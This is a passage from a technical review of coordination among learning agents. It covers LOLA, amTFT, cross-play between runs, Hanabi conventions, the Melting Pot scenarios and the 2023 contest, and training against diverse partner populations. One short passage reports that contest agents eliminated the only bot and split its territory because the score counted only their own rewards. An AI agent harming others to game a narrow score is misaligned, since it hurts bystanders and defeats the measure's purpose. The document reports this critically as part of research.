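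LOLA does not help separate runs choose the same concert. In the symmetric concert game, let $p$ and $q$ again be the probabilities that the Bach fan and the Stravinsky fan pick Bach. Without memory, the brackets in the LOLA updates are

$$(5q-2)+5\eta(5p-2) \quad\text{and}\quad (5p-3)+5\eta(5q-3).$$

The two agents' LOLA gradients add up to $5(1+5\eta)(p+q-1)$. The dividing line is still $p+q=1$, as for ordinary learners, but an early imbalance between the two concerts grows faster. LOLA's extra terms also push each agent towards its own favourite from an even start, since insisting now might teach the partner to give way later. If $\eta$ is above 2/15, two agents that both always insist will keep doing so and earn nothing. Each treats its partner as an ordinary learner that will give way, which is wrong when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes this kind of behaviour as arrogant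 and traces it to LOLA's false assumption about the partner.

The other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat or amTFT, extends tit-for-tat to games in which no single action counts as cooperating or defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built it in these steps:

1. Train a pair of cooperative policies by rewarding both agents with the sum of their payoffs.
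2. Train a second pair selfishly, to supply the punishment.
3. During play, follow the cooperative policy and compute the partner's "debit" at each step, meaning how much more the partner gained from its actual action than it would have gained from the cooperative one.
4. When the accumulated debit passes a threshold, switch to the punishing policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then return to cooperation.

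If an agent detects defection by measuring what its partner gains instead of checking its partner's actions, the partner can cooperate in an unfamiliar way without being punished, provided that the payoffs are the same. Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that all cooperative policies are interchangeable and divide the total payoff in the same way. They noted that without this assumption, the agents also have to coordinate on how to cooperate and how to split the gains, and they left that problem open.

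Stastny and colleagues took up that problem. Their version, amTFT(w), trains the cooperative policies on any chosen welfare function $w$, and its punishing policy minimises the partner's reward. They used two welfare functions, the sum of the players' rewards and an inequity-averse function that subtracts a penalty from that sum when the players' recent rewards differ.

### Where cooperation survives cross-play

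The experiments covered four repeated games. Two of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid and get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 points whenever the other agent takes a coin of its colour. If both agents take every coin they can, they average zero points, so both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone.

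The other two games, the lopsided concert game and a bargaining version of the Coin Game, have more than one reasonable form of cooperation. In the Coin Game version, two coins appear at a time. The "cooperation" coin gives a reward only if both agents step on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the agent of the matching colour can take the "disagreement" coin. Always sharing the cooperation coin maximises the agents' total reward, whereas a rule based on equality lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a disagreement coin.

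Comparing these games requires a common scale, and choosing one welfare function for it would take sides in the disagreement under study. Stastny and colleagues instead scored each pair of policies $\pi$ by the rule most favourable to it:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\max_{w}\frac{w(\pi)-w(\pi^d)}{\max_{\pi'}w(\pi')-w(\pi^d)}.$$

Here $\pi^d$ is the outcome when cooperation fails completely. If the candidate rules are the sum and the minimum, meeting at Bach scores 1 because it has the highest sum, and meeting at Stravinsky scores 1 because it has the highest minimum. A mismatch scores 0, so agents can score low only by failing to meet.

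In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and Coin Game, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, scores fell mildly when both agents had trained on the same welfare function and heavily when they had trained on different ones. The fullest figures are for amTFT(w) in the bargaining Coin Game, where the row and the column give the rules followed in the two seats:

| | Sum | Inequity-averse |
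|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The two cells with different rules contain the same two rules in opposite seats, yet one pairing scores 0.12 and the other 0.92, a difference hidden by their average of 0.52. This is probably because the agents' rules conflict in only one pairing. If the agent that gains more from the cooperation coin follows the sum and its partner follows the inequity-averse rule, the partner takes disagreement coins that the first agent doesn't accept. With the rules swapped, the advantaged agent would tolerate those coins, but its partner never takes them. Giving way on both sides therefore does less harm in the Coin Game than in the concert game, where two agents that both give way score zero.

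In the lopsided concert game, some runs that had trained on the sum learned to meet at Stravinsky, and Stastny and colleagues discarded them. The amTFT result therefore shows what happens when agents reliably follow the rule they trained on, and leaves out some of the accidental variation between runs.

LOLA has no explicit welfare function, so its runs were grouped by the outcome the agents had settled on. In the concert game, this grouping nearly guarantees that two runs in the same group will match. In the bargaining Coin Game, almost all LOLA runs were egalitarian. Those labelled utilitarian were only slightly closer to the highest sum, and mixing the groups caused little additional failure.

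### Mistaking disagreement for defection

In the lopsided concert game, amTFT never detects defection. Suppose the Bach fan maximizes the total payoff and goes to Bach, while its partner follows the egalitarian rule and goes to Stravinsky. The partner earns 0 and would have earned 1 by going to Bach, so its debit is −1. Since the partner has gained nothing at the Bach fan's expense, amTFT does not punish it. The Bach fan therefore keeps going to Bach and the partner to Stravinsky, and neither has a way to respond to the disagreement.

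In the bargaining Coin Game, agents make the opposite mistake. When an agent takes a disagreement coin for the sake of equality, it earns more than it would have under its partner's rule, so its debit rises just as a cheat's would. Stastny and colleagues observed their agents punishing partners for this. The debit measures only how much the partner gained, so to tell an egalitarian from a cheat, an agent must also check whether some other fair rule permits the same action. Stastny and colleagues added this check in a norm-adaptive version of amTFT.

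Harsher strategies can make the damage permanent. Stastny and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two policies that are each optimal for their own welfare function can punish each other forever when they meet. Each policy follows its own rule until the partner departs from it, then always takes the action that most limits the partner's payoff. In the lopsided concert game, the Bach fan punishes by always going to Bach and the Stravinsky fan by always going to Stravinsky, so both earn nothing from then on. An observer could not tell from their choices alone whether they were punishing each other or simply insisting on their preferred concert.

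### Do runs of the same code overstate compatibility?

Measuring the gap between seeds of one program may underestimate it, because other developers will write different programs. In the experiment described earlier, Wolski and colleagues found almost no such effect for Other-Play, although the code variants differed in details such as how weights are initialized, whether the learning rate falls over time, and how heavily training discounts future rewards.

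Other-Play, however, is designed to keep agents from making arbitrary choices, which leaves less for the code to influence. Wolski and colleagues also cite Forkel and colleagues (2025), who found that for ordinary learners, the strength of the incentive to keep actions random did change how well agents from separate runs played together.

In the lopsided concert game, a small difference in training code could make two developers' agents miscoordinate. Suppose one developer trains on the raw payoffs and starts every pair near the centre, so nearly all its runs settle on Bach. Another developer first rescales each agent's rewards to a common range, a routine step, and its runs split evenly between the two concerts. The first developer would see almost no drop in payoff when it paired agents from its own different seeds. But when paired with the second developer's agents, its agents would match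 only half the time, and the average payoff would fall from 2.5 to 1.25.

### What a drop in score leaves out

In a repeated game, very different conventions can give the same cross-play average. An average of 1.25 might mean that half the pairings match every time and the rest never do. It might also mean that agents that always go to Bach are meeting agents that take turns, so that every pairing matches in half its rounds. In the concert game, a log of the choices is enough to tell these cases apart. More complicated games need another way to find the convention, and *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) proposes one for Hanabi.

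Hanabi players build a stack of cards from 1 to 5 in each colour, and the team loses a life when someone plays a card that doesn't fit. A computer can use the literal content of the hints and the cards in view to calculate the exact chance that a play will fail. The convention gap is the average of these predicted chances minus the actual failure rate.

Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. In this example from Fukushima and colleagues, eight unseen copies match the hints and three of them fit, so the chance of failure based on the hints' literal content is 5/8. If players in this position fail less often than that, they have probably learned something more from their partners' choice of hints.

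The gap was 26.2 percentage points for pairs of people, 16.4 for people playing with AI partners, and −0.6 for simple rule-based agents playing one another. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the expected gap is zero if the shuffle is fair, the players use only what they have seen, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. The converse doesn't hold, because an agent that plays only cards it is certain about has a gap of exactly zero, however informative its partner is. A positive gap does not require an elaborate convention, since a partner that tends to hint at playable cards also produces one.

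Fukushima and Puphal used the measure to identify particular conventions. They studied a series of agents in which the first level learns to read past actions literally and each later level can read more into them. At level 5, the rule that a colour hint means "play this card" accounts for about 75% of the gap. Cards played straight after such a hint had a 41.1% literal chance of failing but failed only 0.8% of the time. People also used a convention that these agents almost never used, in which a hint about one card means the partner should play a different, unhinted one. When people did this after a colour hint, the literal chance of failure was 69.6% and the actual rate was 5.7%.

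They also blocked conventions. When they blocked the eight largest contributors to the gap one at a time, the agents lost a total of 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered their score by 1.84. In a separate test, agents that couldn't play a card straight after a colour hint often played it a turn later. The agents could convey much the same information in several ways, so losing one convention did little harm while the others remained. A drop in cross-play scores could likewise reflect many small incompatibilities that would each do little harm alone.

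### Why some driving agents show no gap

Agents trained by self-play do not always do much worse with strangers. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers with a method called NOMAD, in which a policy first learns to imitate human drivers in one city and then practises by self-play on a map of another. They paired agents from five seeds in all 25 combinations. For drivers moved from Boston to Singapore, 94.3% of trips succeeded in both self-play and cross-play at the checkpoint with the highest success rate. The results for Singapore to Boston and Singapore to Pittsburgh were similarly close.

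Wang and colleagues credit the human driving data. Every run started from a policy that imitated people, and self-play included a penalty for abandoning actions that were likely under that policy. This is like starting every pair in the concert game at $(0.9, 0.9)$, well inside the Bach basin, so that they all settle on Bach. The map also helps because it fixes the direction of traffic in each lane, so the runs don't have to settle on a side of the road.

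The test may also have included few situations where conventions could conflict. The Singapore test scenes contained a median of three vehicles, and in a typical scene only half were moving. Even before practising on the new map, the Boston policy had collisions in only 3.9% of its Singapore trips and failed far more often by leaving the road or running out of time. The agents mostly had to learn how to handle the roads, which does not depend on a partner's convention.

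A comparison without the human data would help separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues trained drivers from scratch by self-play, and these reached a success rate of about 99% but drove less like people. However, their cross-play tests used the versions with human data, so it is unclear whether drivers trained from scratch would also be compatible across seeds.

The NOMAD drivers did equally well with drivers from every other training seed, but their success rate fell when recordings of human traffic replaced the other cars. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to merge and yield in ways that relied on the other car's cooperation. Some of the drop would probably have happened under any convention, because a recorded car cannot brake or move aside for another car.

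## Melting Pot's visitor and resident tests

Cross-play pairs an agent with whatever partners other training runs produce. Melting Pot, a benchmark that DeepMind researchers released in 2021 and expanded in 2022, instead uses bots whose habits the designers chose in advance. A tester can therefore check, for example, whether an agent that fails with stubborn partners can cope with partners that take turns.

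Developers first train a population of agents in one of Melting Pot's game worlds. They can use any training method, but their agents must not train with the test bots. Each test, or scenario, then puts some of the trained agents (the focal population) into the same world with some of the bots (the background population). The agents already know the map and the rules, so the main change is the company they keep. There is no retraining during the test. The score is the average return of the focal agents,

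$$\bar R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}[R_i],$$

where $m$ is the number of focal agents and $R_i$ is the total reward that agent $i$ collects in an episode. The bots' rewards do not count.

Focal agents are a minority among bots in visitor mode and the majority in resident mode. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) explains the need for both with the example of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be rare or in the majority on the road. A visitor should notice and follow the local convention, while residents should keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar players join them.

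The 2021 version also had a "universalization" test, which filled every seat with copies of one agent. In its battle-of-the-sexes game, an agent could be a Bach fan in one episode and a Stravinsky fan in the next, so an agent that always chose its own favourite would clash with its copies. An agent that always went to Bach would pass easily, because its copies would go there too. The test can expose agents that never give up their favourite, but it is a form of self-play and involves no strangers.

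### One encounter

In Melting Pot's battle-of-the-sexes game, Bach or Stravinsky in the Matrix, players walk around a map collecting Bach items and Stravinsky items. A player starts an encounter by firing a beam at another player, and their two inventories determine the payoffs. In the 2022 version, each trained agent is permanently a Bach fan or a Stravinsky fan, and an encounter gives rewards only if it involves one of each. The underlying payoffs are the usual 3 and 2 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

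The share of each item in a player's inventory acts as the probability of choosing that concert. If $x$ is the share of Bach items in the Bach fan's inventory and $y$ is the share in the Stravinsky fan's, the Bach fan earns

$$3xy+2(1-x)(1-y).$$

Both players start with one item of each kind. Suppose each gathers five Stravinsky items, so that each inventory is one-seventh Bach and six-sevenths Stravinsky. The Bach fan earns $3\times\frac{1}{49}+2\times\frac{36}{49}=\frac{75}{49}$, or about 1.53, and the Stravinsky fan earns $\frac{110}{49}$, or about 2.24. If the Bach fan gathers five Bach items instead, each player earns $\frac{30}{49}$, or about 0.61.

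Players who miscoordinate therefore lose less than in the one-shot game, where they get nothing. Two players who meet before gathering anything get 1.25 each, about twice as much as two players who have committed to different concerts. As before, the Bach fan does better by picking Bach when the partner leans towards it enough, which here means that more than two-fifths of the partner's inventory is Bach.

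Players cannot see each other's inventories, but they can watch what a nearby player picks up. An agent can therefore work out which option its partner is going for before it commits to its own, which is impossible in the one-shot game. After an encounter, both players leave the map briefly and return with one item of each kind. Once agents have learned to play, the two-player version usually has more than 50 encounters per episode, so they have plenty of time to adapt.

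### Groups of eight

Agapiou and colleagues, who describe the 2022 version, list seven scenarios for the eight-player game.

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 Bach fan | 7 that always pick Bach |
| 1 | 1 Bach fan | 7 that always pick Stravinsky |
| 2 | 7 | 1 Stravinsky fan that always picks the same concert |
| 3 | Probably 5 | 3 Stravinsky fans that always pick Bach |
| 4 | Probably 5 | 3 Stravinsky fans that always pick Stravinsky |
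| 5 | 1 Bach fan | 7 that alternate, starting with Stravinsky twice |
| 6 | 1 Bach fan | 7 that alternate, starting with Bach twice |

The published description of scenarios 3 and 4 lists seven focal agents and three bots, which makes ten players in an eight-player game. The correct number of focal agents is probably five, because the equivalent scenarios for another game, Chicken, have five focal agents and three bots.

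Scenarios 0 and 1 put the same kind of visitor into two populations with opposite conventions. If everyone gathers five items before an encounter, a visitor that always picks Bach earns 2.24 per encounter in the first and 0.61 in the second, an average of 1.43. One that always picks Stravinsky averages 1.07, and one that follows the local convention averages 1.89. Always picking Bach scores a third higher than always picking Stravinsky, though neither strategy adapts, because the visitor in both scenarios is a Bach fan. An algorithm whose training runs happen to settle on Bach would therefore look better at visiting than one whose runs settle on Stravinsky.

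In scenarios 5 and 6, the bots switch concerts after every two picks. A visitor that always picks the same concert would match them about half the time. If each bot counts its own encounters, the seven bots will soon be at different points in this cycle, and a visitor will do better by watching its current partner than by looking for the concert most of the group favours.

### Should residents stick to their convention?

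Agapiou and colleagues advise residents in scenarios 2, 3 and 4 to stick with their chosen equilibrium, if they have one, and present these scenarios as tests of its stability. This is good advice when there is only one bot. An eight-player game normally has four Bach fans and four Stravinsky fans, so the bot is one of four possible partners for each Bach fan. Suppose the residents have settled on Bach and the bot always picks Stravinsky. With the full payoffs of 3 and 2 and evenly spread encounters, a Bach fan averages 2.25 by sticking to Bach and 0.5 by switching alone.

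With three bots, following the advice can lower a resident's payoff. All three bots are Stravinsky fans, so if there are five residents, four are Bach fans and one is a Stravinsky fan. Each Bach fan has four possible partners, three of them bots. If the residents have settled on Bach and the bots always pick Stravinsky, a Bach fan averages 0.75 by sticking to Bach and 1.5 by being the only resident to switch. The table gives the average for all five residents.

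| Residents' convention | Bots' choice | Residents stick | Residents all switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | Stravinsky | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Stravinsky | Bach | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The residents would get the same averages as in the last column if they kept their convention among themselves and followed the bots' choice only when meeting bots. This kind of stability is more sensible, but the residents would have to recognise the bots. Players can also choose whom to approach, although four Bach fans can't all rely on meeting the one resident Stravinsky fan.

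The number of players is uncertain, and it affects whether a resident has a reason to switch concerts. In a ten-player game with five fans of each concert, the Stravinsky fans would be two residents and three bots. If the residents had settled on Bach and the bots always picked Stravinsky, a Bach fan would average 1.2 with either choice and would have no reason to switch alone.

Residents whose convention matches the bots' choice face no pressure to change, so scenario 3 challenges only populations that have settled on Stravinsky, and scenario 4 only those that have settled on Bach. Since the score measures only rewards, not stability, a population that abandons its convention at the right moment can score higher than one that follows the designers' advice.

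### Two players

The first four two-player scenarios cover every combination of the focal agent's taste and the bot's fixed choice. The table shows what four types of focal agent would earn per encounter if both players always gathered five items of one kind.

| Focal agent picks | 0: Stravinsky fan meets Bach picker | 1: Bach fan meets Bach picker | 2: Stravinsky fan meets Stravinsky picker | 3: Bach fan meets Stravinsky picker | Average |
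|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 1.53 | 2.24 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Always Stravinsky | 0.61 | 0.61 | 2.24 | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| Its own favourite | 0.61 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.61 | 1.43 |
| The partner's choice | 1.53 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.53 | 1.89 |

Comparing scenarios 1 and 3 shows how much reward a Bach fan loses when its partner picks Stravinsky instead of Bach. A fan that follows its partner earns 0.71 less, which is the unavoidable loss from giving way, while one that insists on Bach earns 1.63 less. The two-player design is also symmetric between the two conventions, so agents that always pick Bach average the same as agents that always pick Stravinsky.

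Agents that always choose their favourite option have a higher average score here than agents that have learned a convention, even though two such agents would miscoordinate with each other. A developer who looked only at the average could mistake this inflexibility for a modest ability to adapt. The separate scores would show the difference, since each habit in the table produces a different pattern of scores.

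In scenarios 4 and 5, the bot tries to repeat the focal agent's last choice but sometimes fails. The focal agent can stick to its favourite and wait for the bot to follow. In scenario 6, the bot changes concert after every encounter, and in scenario 7, after every three encounters.

These last four scenarios would expose an agent that only repeats its partner's last choice. Such an agent does well against a partner with a fixed choice, but it never matches the bot in scenario 6 because it is always one encounter behind. In scenario 7 it fails to match the bot in one encounter out of three. If its first choice differs from the copying bot's, the two swap choices after every encounter until the bot makes a mistake. An agent can avoid these problems by watching what the bot is gathering or learning its pattern of choices.

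### What scripted bots leave out

The designers usually create a bot by rewarding it for a chosen behaviour, which the game may not reward. For more complex habits, they train a network to pursue several goals and write a short script that switches between them. According to Leibo and colleagues, the designers then watch each candidate play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and reject any that behave wrongly.

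These bots make the cause of a failure easier to find, but they react to the focal agent only in the ways their designers planned. A stubborn Bach picker still picks Bach after 50 mismatches, so giving way is always the best response to it. A stranger from another training run might give way at the same time, and the two agents could then swap concerts and miss each other again. Scenarios with stubborn bots also can't show whether an agent gives way too easily, because holding out never changes the bot's behaviour.

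The bots' habits are also simple enough for a designer to think of and describe in a sentence. Joint training can produce stranger conventions, such as a choice that depends on where the players are standing. An agent could learn to recognise fixed choices and regular alternation but still be unable to work out a convention like that.

### Baseline results

Agapiou and colleagues tested two general-purpose learning algorithms, ACB and V-MPO, and one for games with several players, OPRE. They also trained prosocial versions, in which all players share their rewards. They ran each algorithm three times per game, training each agent for a billion steps.

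To compare scenarios with different rewards, Melting Pot rescales results so that the worst agent in each scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random. The best is usually an "exploiter", which trains directly in the test scenario with the bots present. If a random agent earns 10 in an episode, an exploiter earns 60 and the tested agents earn 35, the tested agents score $(35-10)/(60-10)=0.5$.

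This scale can mislead when either end is unusual. In the game Coins, the random agent does so badly that every algorithm appears to do well, although none learned to cooperate. In some scenarios from other games, the exploiter does no better than the random agent. Agapiou and colleagues list those scenarios, and none is from Bach or Stravinsky. But in the resident scenarios of Bach or Stravinsky, exploiters train alongside the stubborn bots and can form whatever convention earns the most reward with them. A population that sticks to a different convention, as the designers advise, could therefore score well below 1.

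ACB had the highest average score across all the games, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. In 2021, V-MPO had come first, OPRE second and an earlier version of ACB last. Agapiou and colleagues think ACB improved mainly because they added PopArt, a component that helps an agent learn from rewards of very different sizes. If so, the overall ranking mostly measures how well the algorithms learn in general, and is a poor guide to how well they handle another population's convention.

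Agapiou and colleagues show the results for single scenarios as curves over training, and Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* code repository links to a notebook with the evaluation results. All the algorithms scored close to random on a few groups of games, including the cooking games but not Bach or Stravinsky. In most of the remaining games, the agents beat the random agent but had a lot of room for improvement. Each algorithm had only three runs, so luck could affect the Bach or Stravinsky results considerably.

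The 2021 tests produced the clearest published finding about Bach or Stravinsky. They had two visitor scenarios, one with players who pick Bach and one with players who pick Stravinsky. With their own training partners, prosocial versions of OPRE and A3C (the predecessor of ACB) did about as well as the ordinary versions, but they scored closer to random in the tests. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents learn during training only to cooperate, so defectors can exploit them.

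That explanation fits Stag Hunt, where the same thing happened and a player who hunts stag earns nothing if its partner hunts hare. It fits Bach or Stravinsky less well, because a mismatch there hurts both players. When a Bach fan and a Stravinsky fan share their rewards, each gets 2.5 from a match at either concert. They no longer have a conflict of interest, but they still have to settle on one of two equally good matches. Ordinary agents may have met more disagreement during training and so learned more about responding to it, although the 2021 results do not test this.

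### Berry planting

Melting Pot also includes Allelopathic Harvest, a smaller version of Köster and colleagues' berry game. It has 16 players, 348 plants in three colours and episodes of 2,000 steps. By default, eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green. As in the original, a berry of a player's preferred colour is worth 2 and any other is worth 1.

If $b$ plants share a colour, each unripe berry of that colour ripens with probability $5\times10^{-6}\,b$ at each step. When players eat berries as soon as they ripen, an evenly mixed field produces about 0.20 berries per step and a single-colour field about 0.61. Over an episode, each player gets about 25 berries in the mixed field and 76 in the single-colour one. These are upper limits, because players need time to reach the berries and replant the field.

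In scenario 0, four visiting focal agents that prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. The visitors do better by accepting green. If they kept a quarter of the field red, total production would fall by 37.5%, and only a tenth of the ripe berries would be red, because red is the rarer colour and ripens more slowly. Even if the visitors ate every red berry and made up the rest of an equal share with green ones, each would collect at most about 66 points, compared with the 76 or so each could collect in an all-green field.

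Scenario 1 also has four visitors with the same taste, but the bots plant red. Comparing the two scenarios isolates the ability to follow a convention less cleanly than the two-player concert scenarios do, because a visitor that only eats and never plants can do well in both. The twelve bots do the planting, so this visitor benefits from the local convention without having to recognise it.

In scenario 2, two bots that plant either red or green join fourteen residents, most of whom prefer red. If the bots plant the wrong colour, the designers want the residents to stop them with a beam. One hit freezes a player for 25 steps, and a second hit within 50 steps removes the player for 25 steps and deducts 10 points. Sticking to the convention makes more sense here than in the concert game with three stubborn bots, because two planters are a small minority and a field of one colour ripens faster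 for everyone. But a low score could mean that the residents failed to enforce their convention, that they never formed one, or that too few of them planted.

The bots in these scenarios are more like strangers from another training run than the concert bots are. Agapiou and colleagues trained a set of ACB agents and kept those that planted more green or more red than the others. These bots still do not learn during the test, but at least some of their habits came from learning rather than a script.

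### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest with more than 600 participants. The contest used four games: Allelopathic Harvest, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about sharing the work of cleaning a river, and a game about claiming territory. It did not include Bach or Stravinsky, so its evidence on conflicting conventions comes mainly from Allelopathic Harvest.

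Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios with bots whose details the teams did not have. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. The teams had already seen their scores on 12 of the scenarios and then spent ten days adjusting their agents, so the final test was not entirely new to them. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

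The winning team hand-coded its agents' behaviour, with separate rules for each game and a way to tell focal agents from bots. This distinction solves much of the problem the contest was meant to pose. In the concert game's resident scenarios, for example, it would let agents keep their convention with each other and give way only to the bots.

Many high-scoring teams left the bots with low rewards, especially teams that used hand-written rules. In one territory scenario, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and then divided the territory. This was a winning strategy because the score counted only the focal agents' rewards. Trivedi and colleagues recommend that future contests use several measures of welfare, including the effect on the background population. They would also rank teams on each game separately, because the top two teams excelled at a few games and did badly at others.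 Of the eight teams they profiled, a low-ranking one was the best at the berry game.

In *Beyond the high score* (2025), Tešić, Zhao and colleagues reanalysed the contest to estimate the abilities behind each team's score. Labels on each scenario recorded which social demands it made, such as following a convention or returning a favour. They modelled the expected score in scenario $i$ as

$$\Lambda_i=\prod_j\left[(1-\delta_{ij})\rho+\delta_{ij}\theta_j\right],$$

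where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\theta_j$ is the team's ability to meet that demand, and $\rho$ is its base rate of success when a demand is absent. The model has seven demands. If a team has a base rate of 0.95 and a convention-following ability of 0.6, its expected score is $0.95^7\approx0.70$ in a scenario with none of the demands and $0.95^6\times0.6\approx0.44$ in one that requires only convention-following.

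Some lower-scoring teams had clearly higher estimates for convention-following than some teams above them. The top teams had unusually high base rates, which suggests that they gained much of their advantage in scenarios where these social abilities mattered little. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a team's agents could follow a stranger's convention.

The estimates for convention-following are also uncertain. Tešić and colleagues did not separate a team's social abilities from its skill at particular games, so a team that was good at growing berries could appear good at following conventions. They also note that some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, and they kept only demands that were associated with lower scores across the stronger entries.

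*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses Melting Pot to test MRDG, an agent that adjusts part of its policy network according to what it remembers of other players' behaviour. The paper uses one scenario from each of six games, and MRDG had the highest average reward in all six. The closest of these games to battle of the sexes is Pure Coordination, where players have to gather the same colour but do not care which. MRDG scored 0.75 there, with a standard deviation of 0.06 over four seeds. RPM, an older method that trains agents with stored versions of earlier policies, scored 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the difference could be due to chance. The six games did not include Bach or Stravinsky or Allelopathic Harvest, the two in which players disagree about which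 convention is best.

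## Training against a diverse population of partners

An agent whose training partners all went to Bach never learned what to do with a partner that goes to Stravinsky. The obvious remedy is to train it with both kinds of partner. Most such methods work in two stages. The designer first builds a population of partners, then trains a new agent with randomly chosen members of it. The partners no longer learn during the second stage, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

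Let $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ be the partners and $J(\pi,\pi_k)$ the new agent's expected score when it follows policy $\pi$ and plays with partner $k$. The second stage searches for the policy with the highest average score:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(\pi,\pi_k).$$

This policy is a best response to the whole population. Because the formula averages over partners, a convention that nine partners follow counts nine times as much as one that a single partner follows.

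### The two-fifths threshold

Suppose a Bach fan plays a single round with a partner it can't observe. The threshold for a single partner's probabilities now applies to the whole population, so the Bach fan should pick Bach whenever more than 2/5 of the partners do. It then earns 3 with the partners that pick Bach and nothing with the rest. In an evenly split population it averages 1.5, however many partners there are.

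The Stravinsky fan's threshold is 3/5, so in an evenly split population each fan's best response is to choose its own favourite. If one developer trains a Bach fan against such a population and another trains a Stravinsky fan against one, the two agents will miscoordinate every time they meet.

A varied population is much more useful to an agent that can find out what kind of partner it has. A Bach fan that knew each partner's choice in advance would average 2.5 in the evenly split population. Without that knowledge, it can still average 2.45 over 20 rounds with a partner that never changes concert, by picking Bach in the first round and matching the partner's choice from then on. For this reason, researchers often give the second-stage agent a network with memory. Sriraman and colleagues also added a training task in which the network predicts which partner it is playing with.

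Memory lets an agent adapt to a new partner, but training may still produce a simpler policy that doesn't adapt. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows this in a signalling game. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and the other player guesses the number or passes. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1, and passing earns nothing. Pairs that train together develop their own codes. The guesser sees the right answer after each of the 16 rounds, so it could work out a new partner's code during play. With a small training population, a single best response did about as well as a method that explicitly identifies the type of partner. As the population grew, the single best response fell behind because training produced a fixed policy aimed at doing reasonably well with everyone.

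### Why a large population may hold one convention

Adding partners helps only if they bring new conventions. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained sets of four agents, each in a separate run of a game where two players score by meeting at any of four equally good landmarks. Across five sets, the four agents covered an average of 2.8 landmarks, and in one set all four chose the western landmark. Four runs that each picked a landmark at random would cover an average of $4\left[1-(3/4)^4\right]\approx2.7$, so the result is close to chance, although the paper describes it as a collapse in variety.

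A small set of runs, like a small cross-play test, can miss a convention in the concert game. With 32 runs, both concerts will almost certainly appear even if 80% of runs settle on Bach. But if 99% do, as could happen with lopsided payoffs, there is about a 72% chance that none of the 32 runs will settle on Stravinsky.

Training the partners together makes them less diverse. When every agent has to coordinate with every other, they all have a reason to adopt the same convention, so a population of any size may end up with only one.

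Checkpoints, which are copies of an agent saved at different points in training, have a similar problem. In the run towards Bach tabulated earlier, the Stravinsky fan picked Bach with probability 0.50 at the start, 0.52 halfway through and 0.93 at the end. All three are above 2/5, so a Bach fan's best response to each checkpoint is Bach. At the same points in the run towards Stravinsky, the probabilities were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.02. If all six checkpoints form one population, the average is 0.46, so a Bach fan without memory should still pick Bach.

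Teiletche and colleagues also tested the variety of partners separately from their number, using the cooking game Overcooked. They kept the population at eight partners but changed how many were distinct, filling the remaining places with copies. With one or two distinct partners, every agent they trained failed completely with at least one unfamiliar partner. With three or more, the score with the worst partner rose sharply.

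### Separate runs and checkpoints

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) is the simplest well-known way to build a population. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents by self-play from different seeds. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave 96 partners. The separate runs provide different conventions, and the checkpoints add different levels of skill without extra training.

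In a study with 114 people, teams of a person and an FCP agent delivered more soup in Overcooked than teams of a person and any other agent tested. The other agents included ones trained through self-play, ones trained together as a population, and ones trained with a model that imitated human players.

Much of the benefit came from training with partners of different skill levels rather than different conventions. When Strouse and colleagues left out the two earlier checkpoints, deliveries per episode fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a model of a human player and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners. Skill hardly matters in the one-shot concert game, so these results are less relevant to it than they first appear. There was also some evidence about conventions. In kitchens with two cooking pots, the FCP agent used its preferred pot only 55.5% of the time, close to the human pattern, whereas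 the other agents strongly preferred one pot.

### Rewarding different behaviour

Other methods train the partners to differ instead of leaving it to chance. Lupu and colleagues proposed trajectory diversity, or TrajeDi, in 2021. It trains $n$ partners and their best response (BR) at the same time. As *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) sets it out, the method maximises

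$$J(\mathrm{BR})+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(\pi_i)+J(\mathrm{BR},\pi_i)\right]+\alpha\,\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n).$$

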